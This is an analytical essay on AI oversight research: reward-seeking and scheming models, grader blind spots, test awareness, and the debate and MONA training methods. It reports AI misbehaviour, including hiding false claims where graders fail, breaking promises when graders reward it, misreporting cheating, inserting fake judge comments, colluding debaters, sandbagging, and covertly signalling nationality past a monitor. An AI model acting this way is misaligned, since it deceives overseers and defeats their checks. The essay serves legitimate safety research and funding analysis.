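Nobody hid the mistake in the factory report on purpose, and an expert with enough time could have found it. But an expert who checks a scheming model's work may find nothing wrong, because the work may be fine until the model acts on its hidden goals.

### Why nobody complains

The payroll company could fix its grader because a customer complained. If the payroll model were a schemer, it could instead write excellent software for two years. Customers would renew their contracts, the company would give the model access to more of its systems, and it would sell better than any model the company had made before. Nothing in the company's records would need correcting.

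Customers who worry about scheming can't easily use their money to prevent it. A bank might be willing to pay 10% more for a model that isn't scheming, but if an honest model and a schemer give the same answers on every available test, the company selling the honest one can't prove that it's honest. Customers can't reliably reward honesty until somebody develops a test that distinguishes the two models, and the company that pays for the test may not be the one that profits.

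Models that deceive less skilfully do get caught, and companies will correct them. The correction can go wrong if it covers only what people noticed. Say some of a model's training tasks are impossible as written. The model can admit that it is stuck and score 0, cheat crudely and score 1, or cheat in a way the grader misses and also score 1. After a complaint, the company changes the score for crude cheating to −1. Hidden cheating is now the only way to score above 0 on the impossible tasks. Rewarding honest admissions or removing the impossible tasks would help, but the company has to know which tasks are impossible.

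Removing visible failures can still help a lot. If 15 of 100 trained versions of a model cheat crudely enough to be caught and 5 cheat undetected, throwing out the 15 cuts the true share of cheaters from 20% to about 6%. But the company sees its measured rate fall from 15% to zero, and may decide the problem is solved.

Some alignment researchers think a method too weak to remove deception is worse than no method, because it teaches the model to hide its deception. Others answer that this is true only if the model would have become deceptive anyway, and that otherwise the same feedback just makes it more reliable. Companies have been slower to fix visible failures than some people expected. Greenblatt has said he was wrong to assume that they wouldn't release obviously reward-hacking models. He had thought the problem would be easy to train away.

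### A grader that is right 99% of the time

The grader described earlier misses false claims only when they are in appendices. The company tests it on false claims placed at random in many reports. One in a hundred of these claims is in an appendix, so the grader catches 99% of them.

Suppose two models each write 10,000 reports, and each model's reports contain a total of 200 false claims. One model makes honest mistakes, which can fall anywhere, while the other has learned where the grader fails and puts its false claims there.

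| Model | False claims | False claims in appendices | Missed by the grader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Makes honest mistakes | 200 | 2 | 2 |
| Seeks out the gap | 200 | 200 | 200 |

The company improves the grader so that it misses only claims in appendices longer than fifty pages, and its test score rises to 99.9%. For the honest model, the expected number of missed claims falls from 2 to 0.2. But the deceptive model can put all 200 of its claims in appendices that long, and the grader will miss every one. The average-case error rate has fallen tenfold, but the company is no better protected against the deceptive model, which is the case it should fear most.

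This depends on how well the model understands its grader. A model that had to guess what the grader would miss would usually guess wrong and get caught, so a better grader would protect the company after all.

Random audits also help if the model can't predict them. If the 200 false claims are all in different reports, experts who check 100 of the 10,000 reports and miss nothing in them have about an 87% chance of finding at least one. But if the model tells only one lie, their chance of finding it is 1%, even if that lie is enough to cause a disaster. Oversight methods that make thorough checks cheaper would let the company audit more reports, though it would have to audit half of them to have a 50% chance of catching the single lie.

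### How reward-seeking grew during one training run

Unlike a schemer, a reward-seeking model doesn't need a long-term plan. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model is still hard to detect because it does the same thing as an honest model.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The researchers, from the safety lab Apollo Research and from OpenAI, changed what a model believed about its grader and watched whether its behaviour changed to match. They didn't just put the new belief in the prompt, because the model might not have believed it, or might have recognised a test and done what it thought the testers wanted.

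They made two copies of the model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy read that OpenAI's grader prefers code with double quotation marks and that OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. The other copy read the reverse. (The choice makes no difference to how the code runs.) Both copies then wrote code without seeing the documents again, and the researchers calculated a gap:

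gap = share using double quotes when the grader prefers them − share using double quotes when leadership prefers them

If the shares are 80% and 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that follows leadership has a negative gap. The documents need to show the grader's preferences conflicting with another party's, because a helpful model might otherwise assume that users like whatever the grader likes. Højmark and colleagues saw this happen when they tried documents about only one party.

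To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, it was less reliable for the user-pleasing version, which leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers think this is partly because the original model already favoured the grader.

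The researchers then tested four saved copies from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later copies sided with the grader more strongly than earlier ones. When the documents set users against leadership, or either against an invented European law, the gap between the two sides changed much less over training. So the model wasn't simply becoming more responsive to authority.

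A second experiment used honesty instead of quotation marks. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while leadership demanded honesty, and in the other set they swapped places. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. It broke the promise this often:

| Copy of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
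| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. A test in which the model could falsify a report showed a similar change.

The late copy already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate in the table before it read any of the documents. Believing that the grader rewarded finishing therefore changed little, while believing that it rewarded honesty made the model mostly honest. The honesty result might encourage a company because it suggests that rewarding honesty works, but a model that keeps its promises because of the grader may stop when it thinks nobody is grading them.

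Training a model to cheat on tests also made its behaviour favour graders more in general. Redwood Research supplied versions of two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, that had learned to reward hack. On one coding habit, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points before that training to 86 after it in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 points to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

The o3 evidence comes from one run of a fairly old model, mostly on short programming tasks. Released models have had safety training, so customers shouldn't expect anything like 87% of promises to fail. Still, Højmark and colleagues give a reason to doubt that ordinary training would remove reward-seeking. Developers usually fix a bad shortcut by adding examples in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. A reward-seeker that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will get those examples right too, so training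 won't penalize its reward-seeking.

Standard tests can miss the problem as well. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments it could find. This "Hacker Opus" did no worse than the ordinary model on alignment tests that didn't involve hacking or grading. But when Anthropic told the model it would be graded and made the grader visible, it did things it otherwise refused to do.

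Companies did much of this research themselves, even though customers weren't complaining. Without complaints to prompt it, the research depends on someone inside the company deciding to look for the problem.

### Why varied training favours reward-seeking

The growth in o3 has a fairly simple mathematical explanation. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists developed to describe how traits spread through a population. In a simple version where training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its average reward:

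change in the trait's share = covariance of trait and reward / average reward

The covariance is positive if attempts with the trait receive more reward on average than attempts without it. Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 10% of attempts. Those attempts succeed 60% of the time and the rest succeed 50% of the time, so the average reward is 0.51. The covariance is 0.1 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.51, or 0.009. Dividing by 0.51 gives an increase of about 1.8 percentage points, so the model now thinks about its grader in 11.8% of attempts. After twenty rounds with the same success rates, it does so in 81% of attempts, even though the company never rewarded this directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* found the same effect in a small artificial model, where traits correlated with reward became more common even though the reward formula didn't include them.

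This doesn't yet explain why a model would learn to think about graders rather than learn a separate trick for each kind of task. *Physics of RL*, an essay on how reinforcement learning shapes models, hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

A toy calculation, much simpler than a real training run, shows why. A company has enough computing power for 200 rounds, which it divides equally among k kinds of task. A trick that works on one kind of task gets practice in only 200/k rounds, but asking "what does the grader want?" gets practice in all 200. Each round of practice makes a strategy 1.1 times as strong, and reward-seeking starts out a million times weaker than the tricks. At the end:

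strength of reward-seeking relative to a trick = 0.000001 × 1.1^(200 − 200/k)

| Kinds of task | Reward-seeking relative to a trick |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.000001 |
| 2 | 0.014 |
| 4 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 28 |

Reward-seeking never catches up when there is only one kind of task, but with four kinds it is already ahead, even though the company has done no extra training. *Physics of RL* finds something similar in a different toy model, where enough variety lets reward-seeking win even from a very low starting probability. Each tenfold drop in that probability requires the variety to grow by roughly the same factor.

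The table leaves out the strategy developers want, which is to do what the user asked. That strategy also works on every kind of task, and it earns less reward than reward-seeking only where the grader makes mistakes. Suppose reward-seeking always earns the reward, while honest work loses it on the 1% of tasks that the grader gets wrong. Under the same Price equation assumption, each round multiplies the odds of reward-seeking against honest work by 1/0.99. After 1,000 rounds, the odds have grown about 23,000-fold. If the grader is wrong on only 0.1% of tasks, they grow 2.7-fold over the same number of rounds.

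Ordinary work on graders, like that in Project A, could do a lot to stop reward-seeking from developing, but it does much less once a model is already reward-seeking. With a perfect grader, the odds of reward-seeking would stop growing, but they would fall only if thinking about the grader slowed the model down or led it into errors. The timing of grader improvements therefore matters to a funder, as well as their size.

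### Models that suspect a test

A schemer also has to judge when it is safe to misbehave. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* that leading models are increasingly able to recognise when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour.

How much this matters depends on how often a model also suspects a test during real work. Suppose that in 95% of tests, it suspects it is being tested. If it also suspects a test in 95% of real jobs, its suspicion can't help it tell the two apart, and it might behave well everywhere to be safe. If it suspects a test in only 5% of real jobs, it can tell them apart quite well, and good behaviour in tests would be much weaker evidence of good behaviour in real jobs.

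Developers take the problem seriously. OpenAI says awareness of being tested has already affected the results of some alignment evaluations. Anthropic says in its 2026 risk report, as described in Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. Anthropic now makes some tests more realistic by basing them on records of real work inside the company.

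Oversight methods other than tests are also under pressure. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a study for AISI based on interviews with 25 experts, found more than twenty ways people could lose the ability to detect bad behaviour in AI systems. The experts disagreed about whether giving a model staged chances to misbehave still provides meaningful evidence. AISI said at the time that existing techniques largely worked well on current systems. But by December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties those techniques rely on were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

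In *Loss of Oversight*, "oversight" means the ability to detect bad behaviour. Scalable oversight requires more, because its judgments have to be good enough to train a superhuman system on. If researchers can't tell whether a model is behaving well only for the test, they can't safely use its test behaviour as a training signal.

Asking a model whether it cheated is easy but unreliable. AISI gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic security exercises with clear rules, and all five sometimes broke them. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports cheating rates from 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. When AISI asked afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong in fewer than half of cases. AISI cautions that cheating needn't involve an intention to deceive. It found no clear link between cheating and general capability, and thinks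 the details of training matter a good deal, so companies may be able to reduce cheating.

### Can better oversight catch a schemer?

Some alignment researchers rank methods by the hardest version of the problem each could solve. In one such ranking, scalable oversight should be enough for models that deceive only to get a better score on the task in front of them, because testing them in new situations will expose the deception. Catching models that have long-term goals and keep up a consistent deception would also require interpretability tools that can find signs of deception inside the model.

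The claim about long-term deception seems right for any method that checks only outputs, because even a better critic can't find a flaw in a report that has none. The claim about score-chasing looks too optimistic after the o3 results, since a model that predicts its grader well can pass in new situations too. But such a model will do good work wherever the grading is good, so scalable oversight is more useful against reward-seekers than against schemers, as long as people keep grading.

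Companies may develop some of the interpretability tools themselves. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that the startup Goodfire used signals from inside models during training to discourage cheating. So far it has tried this on models about 1/300th the size of the leading ones, and only for kinds of behaviour that researchers had already catalogued. A signal used in training also becomes part of the grader, so training could favour forms of cheating that the signal doesn't pick up.

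Krueger raises a more basic objection in *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research*. He sees a "chicken-and-egg" problem whenever an AI helps with the checking. People trust the new system because a trusted assistant checked it, and they trusted that assistant because of an earlier one. Such a chain can work, as a proof by induction does, but it needs a first assistant that is known to be safe, and Krueger doesn't think anyone has built one.

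The obvious candidate for a first assistant is a model too weak to scheme, which people can check without help. Each generation must then pass on its trustworthiness to the next. If each has a 95% chance of doing so, the chance that ten in a row succeed is only about 60%.

Another answer is that the assistant doesn't have to be trustworthy if people can check what it says. When an AI critic points to a missing side effect, a person can open the appendix and look. But this works only for flaws the critic mentions. A deceptive critic could mention ten small, real flaws and leave out the one that matters. Debate is meant to address this by rewarding an opponent for pointing out what the other side left out.

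The commenter on Krueger's post who would rather discourage bigger models thinks worries about deception strengthen the argument for oversight research, because making a model of a given size more useful could plausibly reduce the risk. If a dangerously deceptive model appears, people will want well-aligned AI systems to help them deal with it. Somebody would still have to establish that those systems are well aligned, so the circularity remains. Even so, these arguments mean a funder shouldn't dismiss oversight research just because it can't detect a perfect schemer.

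Cotra conceded in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* that her proposed projects weren't designed to uncover treachery, but argued that "mini-treachery" would probably come before full-blown treachery. Researchers with experience of how models learn could look for the areas where small betrayals were most likely and study them there before models could cause a catastrophe. She also thought the objection was a weak reason to prefer the alternatives, because few of them addressed treachery directly and none seemed as practical.

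Her prediction looks fairly good so far. Researchers found reward-seeking in o3 and strange behaviour in Hacker Opus, and neither model could have taken over the world. They have also seen a possible early sign of scheming. Apollo Research, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Misaligned!*, found that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 sometimes reasons, unprompted, about how its present actions could become training data and change its future self. A model would need to reason this way to fake good behaviour effectively during training. Apollo detected this reasoning in only one or two of every thousand runs.

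Small deceptions are a useful warning only if people see enough of them. The ones researchers catch come from models that aren't yet good at hiding them, and a fix that works on those models may not work on better deceivers. Researchers can partly guard against this by keeping some tests out of training, so that good results on them are more likely to mean the model has changed and hasn't just learned the tests. But a company in a hurry to remove an embarrassing fault has an incentive to train on everything it has, including those tests.

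### Scheming or oversight

In a 2026 exchange about Greenblatt's essay on misalignment, a commenter argued that the AI safety community invests too much in scheming research relative to scalable oversight research. The commenter pointed out that current AI systems generally admit their mistakes when asked and don't strategically cover them up. Since thoughtful people had expected systems this capable to behave worse, the commenter said, they should now change their priorities.

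Greenblatt agreed with part of this but thought the good news was smaller. He had never considered scheming likely at this level of capability, so he learned very little when none appeared. He now thinks that in 2024 he would have put about a 2% chance on models like Anthropic's Mythos being schemers. In a draft from October that year, he gave about 4% for considerably more capable models.

He also thought the field had invested too little in making AI better at conceptual work that is extremely hard to check, which is close to the commenter's view. But he thought it had also invested too little in AI control and model organisms, and he had no strong opinion on whether scheming gets too much attention overall.

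Greenblatt's rough guess was that a third of the risk comes from schemers that appear before AI makes human researchers obsolete. The other two thirds come from later systems, so capable that people should ideally have handed safety research over to trustworthy AI by then. Those later systems can include schemers too. Although the later share is larger, he recommended putting perhaps 1.5 times as much effort into the earlier schemers as into making the handover succeed, because he thinks it is much harder to improve the handover without also speeding up AI in general.

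Those numbers imply that work on the earlier schemers is much more tractable than work on the later dangers. If every doubling of effort brings the same amount of progress, effort should be divided in proportion to risk times tractability. The earlier schemers account for half as much risk as the later dangers, so work on them deserves 1.5 times the effort only if it is three times as tractable. A funder who thinks it is only twice as tractable should split the money equally.

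The commenter doubted that difference. There are many things to try in preparing for the handover, as in ordinary AI development, while there seemed to be fewer ways to reduce scheming. The commenter admitted that handover work overlaps with making AI more capable, which makes it less distinctive and more awkward for safety researchers, but still found it plausible that more of them should do it.

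The overlap with commercial work lowers *p* for the handover, as it did for Project A. Greenblatt's 1.5 already includes this effect. A funder who starts from his figure and then discounts handover work again because companies will do it anyway counts the same objection twice.

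## Whether companies would find and adopt debate and similar methods

Debate and MONA are methods for training models whose work people can't fully check. In debate, a second AI argues against the first AI's answer in front of a judge. MONA changes how training gives credit for a long series of actions. In February 2025, Rohin Shah, who works on both methods at Google DeepMind, and Fabien Roger, another safety researcher, discussed whether research on them would change what companies do. They disagreed about *p* and *a* in the simple model. Much depends on how the methods work and on experiments that mostly came after their discussion.

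### Why honesty should win a debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game between two AI systems, Alice and Bob. Both answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides who gave the most useful true information. The game is zero-sum, so anything that raises Alice's chance of winning lowers Bob's equally. Training rewards the winner. After training, a company can skip the debate and use only the opening answers.

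In one example of a debate, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge might not have thought of any of this, but can follow each step. If Bob had made up the express service, Alice could win by saying so.

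Debate rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, both debaters should tell the truth as convincingly as they can once training reaches an equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

They also give an argument from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. Suppose Alice says there are 170 prime numbers up to 1,000, when there are really 168. The judge can add and can test one number, but has no time to test a thousand. Alice therefore has to say how many primes lie in each half of the range. Her two figures must add up to 170, so at least one is wrong. Her opponent, Bob, picks a wrong one, and Alice has to split that half again. After about ten splits, they are arguing about a single number,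 which the judge tests. A range of a billion numbers would take only about thirty splits. If Alice had told the truth throughout, Bob would have had no wrong figure to pick.

More generally, let H be the judge's verdict on a question q after hearing Alice's statement x and Bob's reply y. With perfect play, Alice wins a two-statement debate if

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = yes

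Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every", which lets the same judge settle harder questions. A judge who only checks one AI's answer can handle problems whose solutions are quick to verify. With long enough debates and perfect play, the judge can handle every problem in PSPACE, a much larger class containing the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the number of points the judge needs to check grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. If the problem grows from a thousand parts to a million, the judge's work roughly doubles.

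Irving and colleagues call the complexity results analogies, because real debaters don't play perfectly and real judges make mistakes. In their only experiment, which was small, two programs argued about which digit an image showed by revealing pixels to a weak classifier. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

The prime-counting debate works because Bob can always tell which half is wrong. In other debates, he may know that Alice is lying without being able to find the lie.

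Suppose x is the product of two enormous primes. Both debaters can use a fast test to learn that x isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice still claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of x into ten ranges and says that none contains a factor. One of those ten claims is false, but Bob can only guess which. If he guesses right, Alice divides that range into ten smaller ones. His chance of picking the range that contains the factor three rounds in a row is one in a thousand.

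Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* reports that it also turned up in early experiments. An earlier solution, in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), lets an honest debater win with limited computing power, but the debaters have to write out the entire argument in a form people could check. For a large change to a program, that would mean documenting how and why every piece works.

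Prover-estimator debate, which first appeared in 2025, gives Bob an easier job. Instead of finding the flaw, he says how likely each of Alice's claims is to be true. Alice then picks a claim and says whether his probability is too high or too low. Apart from a factor that changes from round to round, her reward is

reward = direction × (truth − Bob's probability)

Direction is +1 if she says "too low" and −1 if she says "too high". Truth is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and Bob's reward is the opposite of hers. (Until the last round, Bob's estimates for the next, smaller claims stand in for the truth. Human judgment settles the last round.)

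In the factoring example, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so each has a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and otherwise loses 0.9. On average, she no longer gains anything by lying, even though Bob never found the flaw.

Bob can also defeat some true arguments by doubting every step a little. An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts add up to only a small doubt about the whole. Formally, if each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong.

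If 400 of 600 studies find that a drug works, errors would have to overturn 100 of those 400, or a quarter, before the majority disappeared. So ρ is 4, and a 1% doubt about each study means at most a 4% doubt about the majority. In a proof with 100 essential steps, ρ is 100, and a 1% doubt about each step could leave the conclusion worthless. The protocol rejects such an argument even if it is correct, unless Alice can find one that is less sensitive to small errors. This makes the method safer but less useful, and a company would notice the lost usefulness before the added safety.

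The guarantee also takes a lot of computation when Alice makes many claims at once, because the bound on Bob's computing power contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims per round. This factor is about 33,000 for five claims and about a billion for ten. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem that came from the original definition of stability.

Guan and Hou describe *When Debate Fails* as the first complete trial of this protocol with language models. They used long reasoning tasks with checkable answers and carefully matched the rewards to the theory, but they still report a problem with the debaters' incentives.

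### What happened when researchers trained with debate

Early attempts to train debaters didn't make judges significantly more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first success, on reading comprehension. But the debaters argued for answers the researchers had assigned, so the experiment couldn't show whether debate teaches a model to give better answers of its own.

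Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that solved about 67% of the problems by itself and didn't change during training. In the baseline, the judge read a solution by Alice, the model being trained, and decided whether her final answer was right. In debate, it also read a short critique by Bob, the same model with different instructions.

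The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured Alice, she received 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress, except in a third set-up that showed how well training could go with a perfect answer key:

| Training signal | Peak accuracy on new problems |
| --- | --- |
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge with a critic | 74.7% |
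| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. The gain was only about two points, from three baseline runs and four debate runs, so the exact percentage isn't very reliable.

The results after the peak matter more. With the judge alone, Alice's accuracy fell as her reward kept rising. She learned to insert fake comments from the judge or Bob, which appeared in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With debate, her accuracy levelled off instead of falling. A company without an answer key couldn't tell when to stop training, so it would benefit from a method that doesn't get worse with further training.

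Bob was less impressive. He found real gaps in Alice's reasoning but also quibbled about the wording of problems. At first he was instructed to admit when she was right, but he learned in training to stop doing so. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a shorter account of the work, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare his role to a defence lawyer's. They mostly don't mind if he lies, because the company will keep only Alice's opening answer.

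However, when Bob's critiques had no length limit, he fooled the judge with long attacks and Alice's accuracy collapsed. The successful runs limited his critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which may also prevent him from explaining a subtle error.

We can learn little from these results about a model that is trying to deceive. Kenton and colleagues instructed Alice to give wrong answers in some runs, but she learned in training to ignore the instruction. They call this a relatively mild test and leave learned misbehaviour to future work. In a test closer to deliberate deception, Brown, Kirch and colleagues found that debate training improved small models more slowly when the models were underperforming on purpose.

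If Alice and Bob are schemers, they could also collude. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that debate gives accurate verdicts only if both sides try their hardest to win. They want to start with models that aren't misaligned enough to collude, and to keep training mistakes from making those models more misaligned. Debate would then help prevent schemers from developing, but it might not reform or catch one that already existed.

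### Rewarding a step on a forecast

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) introduces "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (MONA), a method designed at Google DeepMind to prevent multi-step reward hacks, in which a model uses one action to set up an undeserved reward for a later one.

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for its own reward and for the rewards that follow. MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's forecast:

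ordinary credit = reward now + later rewards

MONA credit = reward now + overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be

A model can still learn long plans this way, but only plans whose steps look sensible to the overseer in advance.

In one experiment, a model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. The score for the tests covered only whether they were correct, not whether they were thorough. The score for the program depended on how many of the model's own tests it passed. With some invented scores, the incentive looks like this:

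| Choice | Score for tests | Score for program | Ordinary credit for the tests | MONA credit for the tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thorough tests | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Trivial tests | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Ordinary training taught the model to write trivial tests, and MONA removed the incentive to do so. The model trained with MONA had lower measured reward, but its programs did better on separate, more thorough tests.

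Another experiment used loan applications. In the invented data, an applicant's nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The model had to summarize each application without mentioning nationality and then decide from the summary alone. With ordinary training, it learned to hint at nationality through its tone. For example, it described the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that checked for mentions of nationality detected almost nothing. With MONA, the model's decisions didn't depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without that information.

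MONA can't prevent a hack that takes only one step. The programming model could still write code that detects the tests and prints the expected answers, and a chatbot could still flatter its users. Farquhar and colleagues also didn't test a model that already tended to deceive. MONA stops training from rewarding multi-step hacks, but a model might attempt one for some other reason.

A safer method's alignment tax is its extra cost or lost performance. MONA loses performance because a model won't learn good strategies that its overseer fails to appreciate. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that experts took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. An overseer forecasting the move's value would probably have rated it poorly. The tax is smaller if the overseer forecasts well or if training accounts for outcomes a few steps ahead, but a longer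 horizon also brings back some of the danger. Farquhar and colleagues recommend against using MONA on current systems because those systems can do only limited harm.

### What Roger and Shah disagreed about

The exchange took place in comments on Open Philanthropy's call for research proposals. Shah was disappointed that the call said so little about how to build AI that does what its developer intends. He wanted more work on oversight methods that researchers actually use to train models, on MONA, and on systems that combine several safety methods.

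Roger stressed that he had low confidence, but he thought it would be hard for such work to help. If a method improved capabilities, he expected companies to find and use it anyway, which makes *p* low in the simple model. If it didn't, he expected them not to adopt it, because the case that it reduced risk would be weak, which makes *a* low.

He said he would change his mind if the research did any of three things. First, it could produce a method with good safety properties and little or no alignment tax. The method would be too hard for companies to get working by default, but they would use it once somebody had shown them how. Second, it could show that going without a method is dangerous enough to justify using it despite its alignment tax. Third, it could speed up AI on work that matters especially for safety, such as conceptual alignment research, compared with companies' default training.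 Shah gave some weight to all three. For MONA, he relied about equally on the first two. For debate, he relied mostly on the first and partly on the third.

Roger guessed that if debate improved average-case feedback quality, people working on capabilities would notice and use it, including the many academics who try to improve RLHF. He saw no need for safety researchers to speed this up. He was more interested in testing debate against schemers, or against subtle reward hacking that ordinary tests of feedback don't reveal.

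Shah said he would bet weakly against this. He expected that debate would need "lots of fiddly design decisions" before anyone saw the benefits, and that experiments would be expensive because they train several AI agents against each other. He also said that by improving average-case feedback he meant dealing with subtle reward hacking. Roger admitted he had been a bit sloppy, and they agreed that the funder's list left out some valuable kinds of debate research.

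Part of the disagreement was therefore about words, but the distinction matters. The judge in the DeepMind experiment got worse because Alice learned to fool it. A test on ordinary solutions, such as those Alice wrote before training, wouldn't have shown that debate prevents this. An AI company would find that out only by training for long enough, on tasks where it could measure how much worse the judge got.

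Roger thought a company that had trouble with long-term planning would obviously make its training more short-sighted, as MONA does, and wouldn't need experiments in toy settings to work that out. Shah agreed that the algorithm was easy, and thought companies could use MONA almost immediately. He thought the hard part was producing forecasts good enough for the model to perform well, and that nobody had tried to solve this problem. He expected MONA to do badly if a company made its first attempt when problems arose, but much better if somebody had practised beforehand.

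He also doubted that companies would recognize the problem. A coding agent might learn to leave out error checks because the program then runs faster. When the program failed months later, the company would blame bad luck and fix one bug at a time. If it had also trained another agent with MONA, it might have noticed that this agent's code caused fewer failures. Roger found this plausible, and more likely once such failures began to appear in products. At some point, he added a note to his first comment saying that he had been at least somewhat wrong.

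Shah also said that debate didn't work yet, but he put the chance above 50% that his team would demonstrate decent results with language models by the end of 2025, possibly in a toy domain. Kenton and colleagues, who include Shah, published such results in August 2026, about eight months after that deadline. The team may have had good results earlier without publishing them. But they describe the paper as the first evidence that this kind of debate training reduces reward hacking, so on the public record the forecast probably failed. The success with reading comprehension doesn't count towards the forecast, because it was published five months before Shah said debate didn't work. The delay does support his view that debate is hard to get right.

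### Would companies find the methods by themselves?

Results on debate since 2025 mostly support Shah. Besides limiting Bob's words, the DeepMind team had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable. Comparing solutions in pairs and having Alice write in numbered steps both did worse than the judge alone. Allowing draws, or using a critic that didn't learn, did no better. Another team, whose experiment Kenton and colleagues discuss, got more accurate answers from debate training, but its critic increasingly fooled the judge. A company that tried one of these versions for a month could easily have concluded that debate wasn't worth pursuing.

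A simple critic is much easier to find. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles, without training them. The baseline was a judge that saw only the first model's defense of its answer. In three pairs, adding a critic improved the judge's grading by 7 to 16 points on a scale that weighs right and wrong answers equally. In the other two, it made no real difference. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further replies added nothing measurable. Companies already train graders that write critiques, as DeepSeek did in 2025, so a safety researcher who proposes one more critic probably has a low *p*.

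It is less clear whether companies also need to train the critic. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by generating many solutions and critiques and selecting the ones that did best with the judge. This took about 52,500 model calls and $500 per question. Adding a critic generally helped, but selecting stronger critiques made almost no difference. In the DeepMind experiments, however, a critic that didn't learn was no better than having no critic.

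One possible explanation is that selecting among existing answers puts much less pressure on the judge than a long training run does. Arcadia Alignment suggests that stronger critics may start to help only once the first model has learned to exploit an ordinary critic. If so, companies would adopt simple critics early and find out later, during expensive training, that they aren't enough. Work on critics that stay reliable under heavy training would then have a higher *p* than work on critics in general.

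Capabilities researchers are at least aware of the term "debate". *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trains a model to solve problems alone and to make good use of a debate, which improves its accuracy at both. But the rewards come from checkable answers, so the method doesn't provide feedback where answers can't be checked. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) found that developers used self-play, in which a model trains against itself, mainly to generate training data for weaker models rather than as a live alignment method.

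A company also has no reason to use debate on mathematics if it has the answers, since training on them gave better results. Companies would need evidence that debate works on tasks without known answers, which the DeepMind team hasn't tested yet. If the mathematics results carried over to those tasks, the tax could be negative. Debate needs more training steps, but using the same computing power to train longer with the judge alone would make the model worse.

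Shah's team was already working on debate in February 2025 and took another eighteen months to publish. If a company without this research would be eighteen months behind, *p* in the earlier ten-year example is 15%, three times the value for Project A. But Shah thought the main obstacle in 2025 might be that models weren't capable enough. If so, a company that starts later, with better models, could catch up faster. Debate researchers may also have spent years on experiments that would be easy today, as Christiano thought he had done with the step after RLHF.

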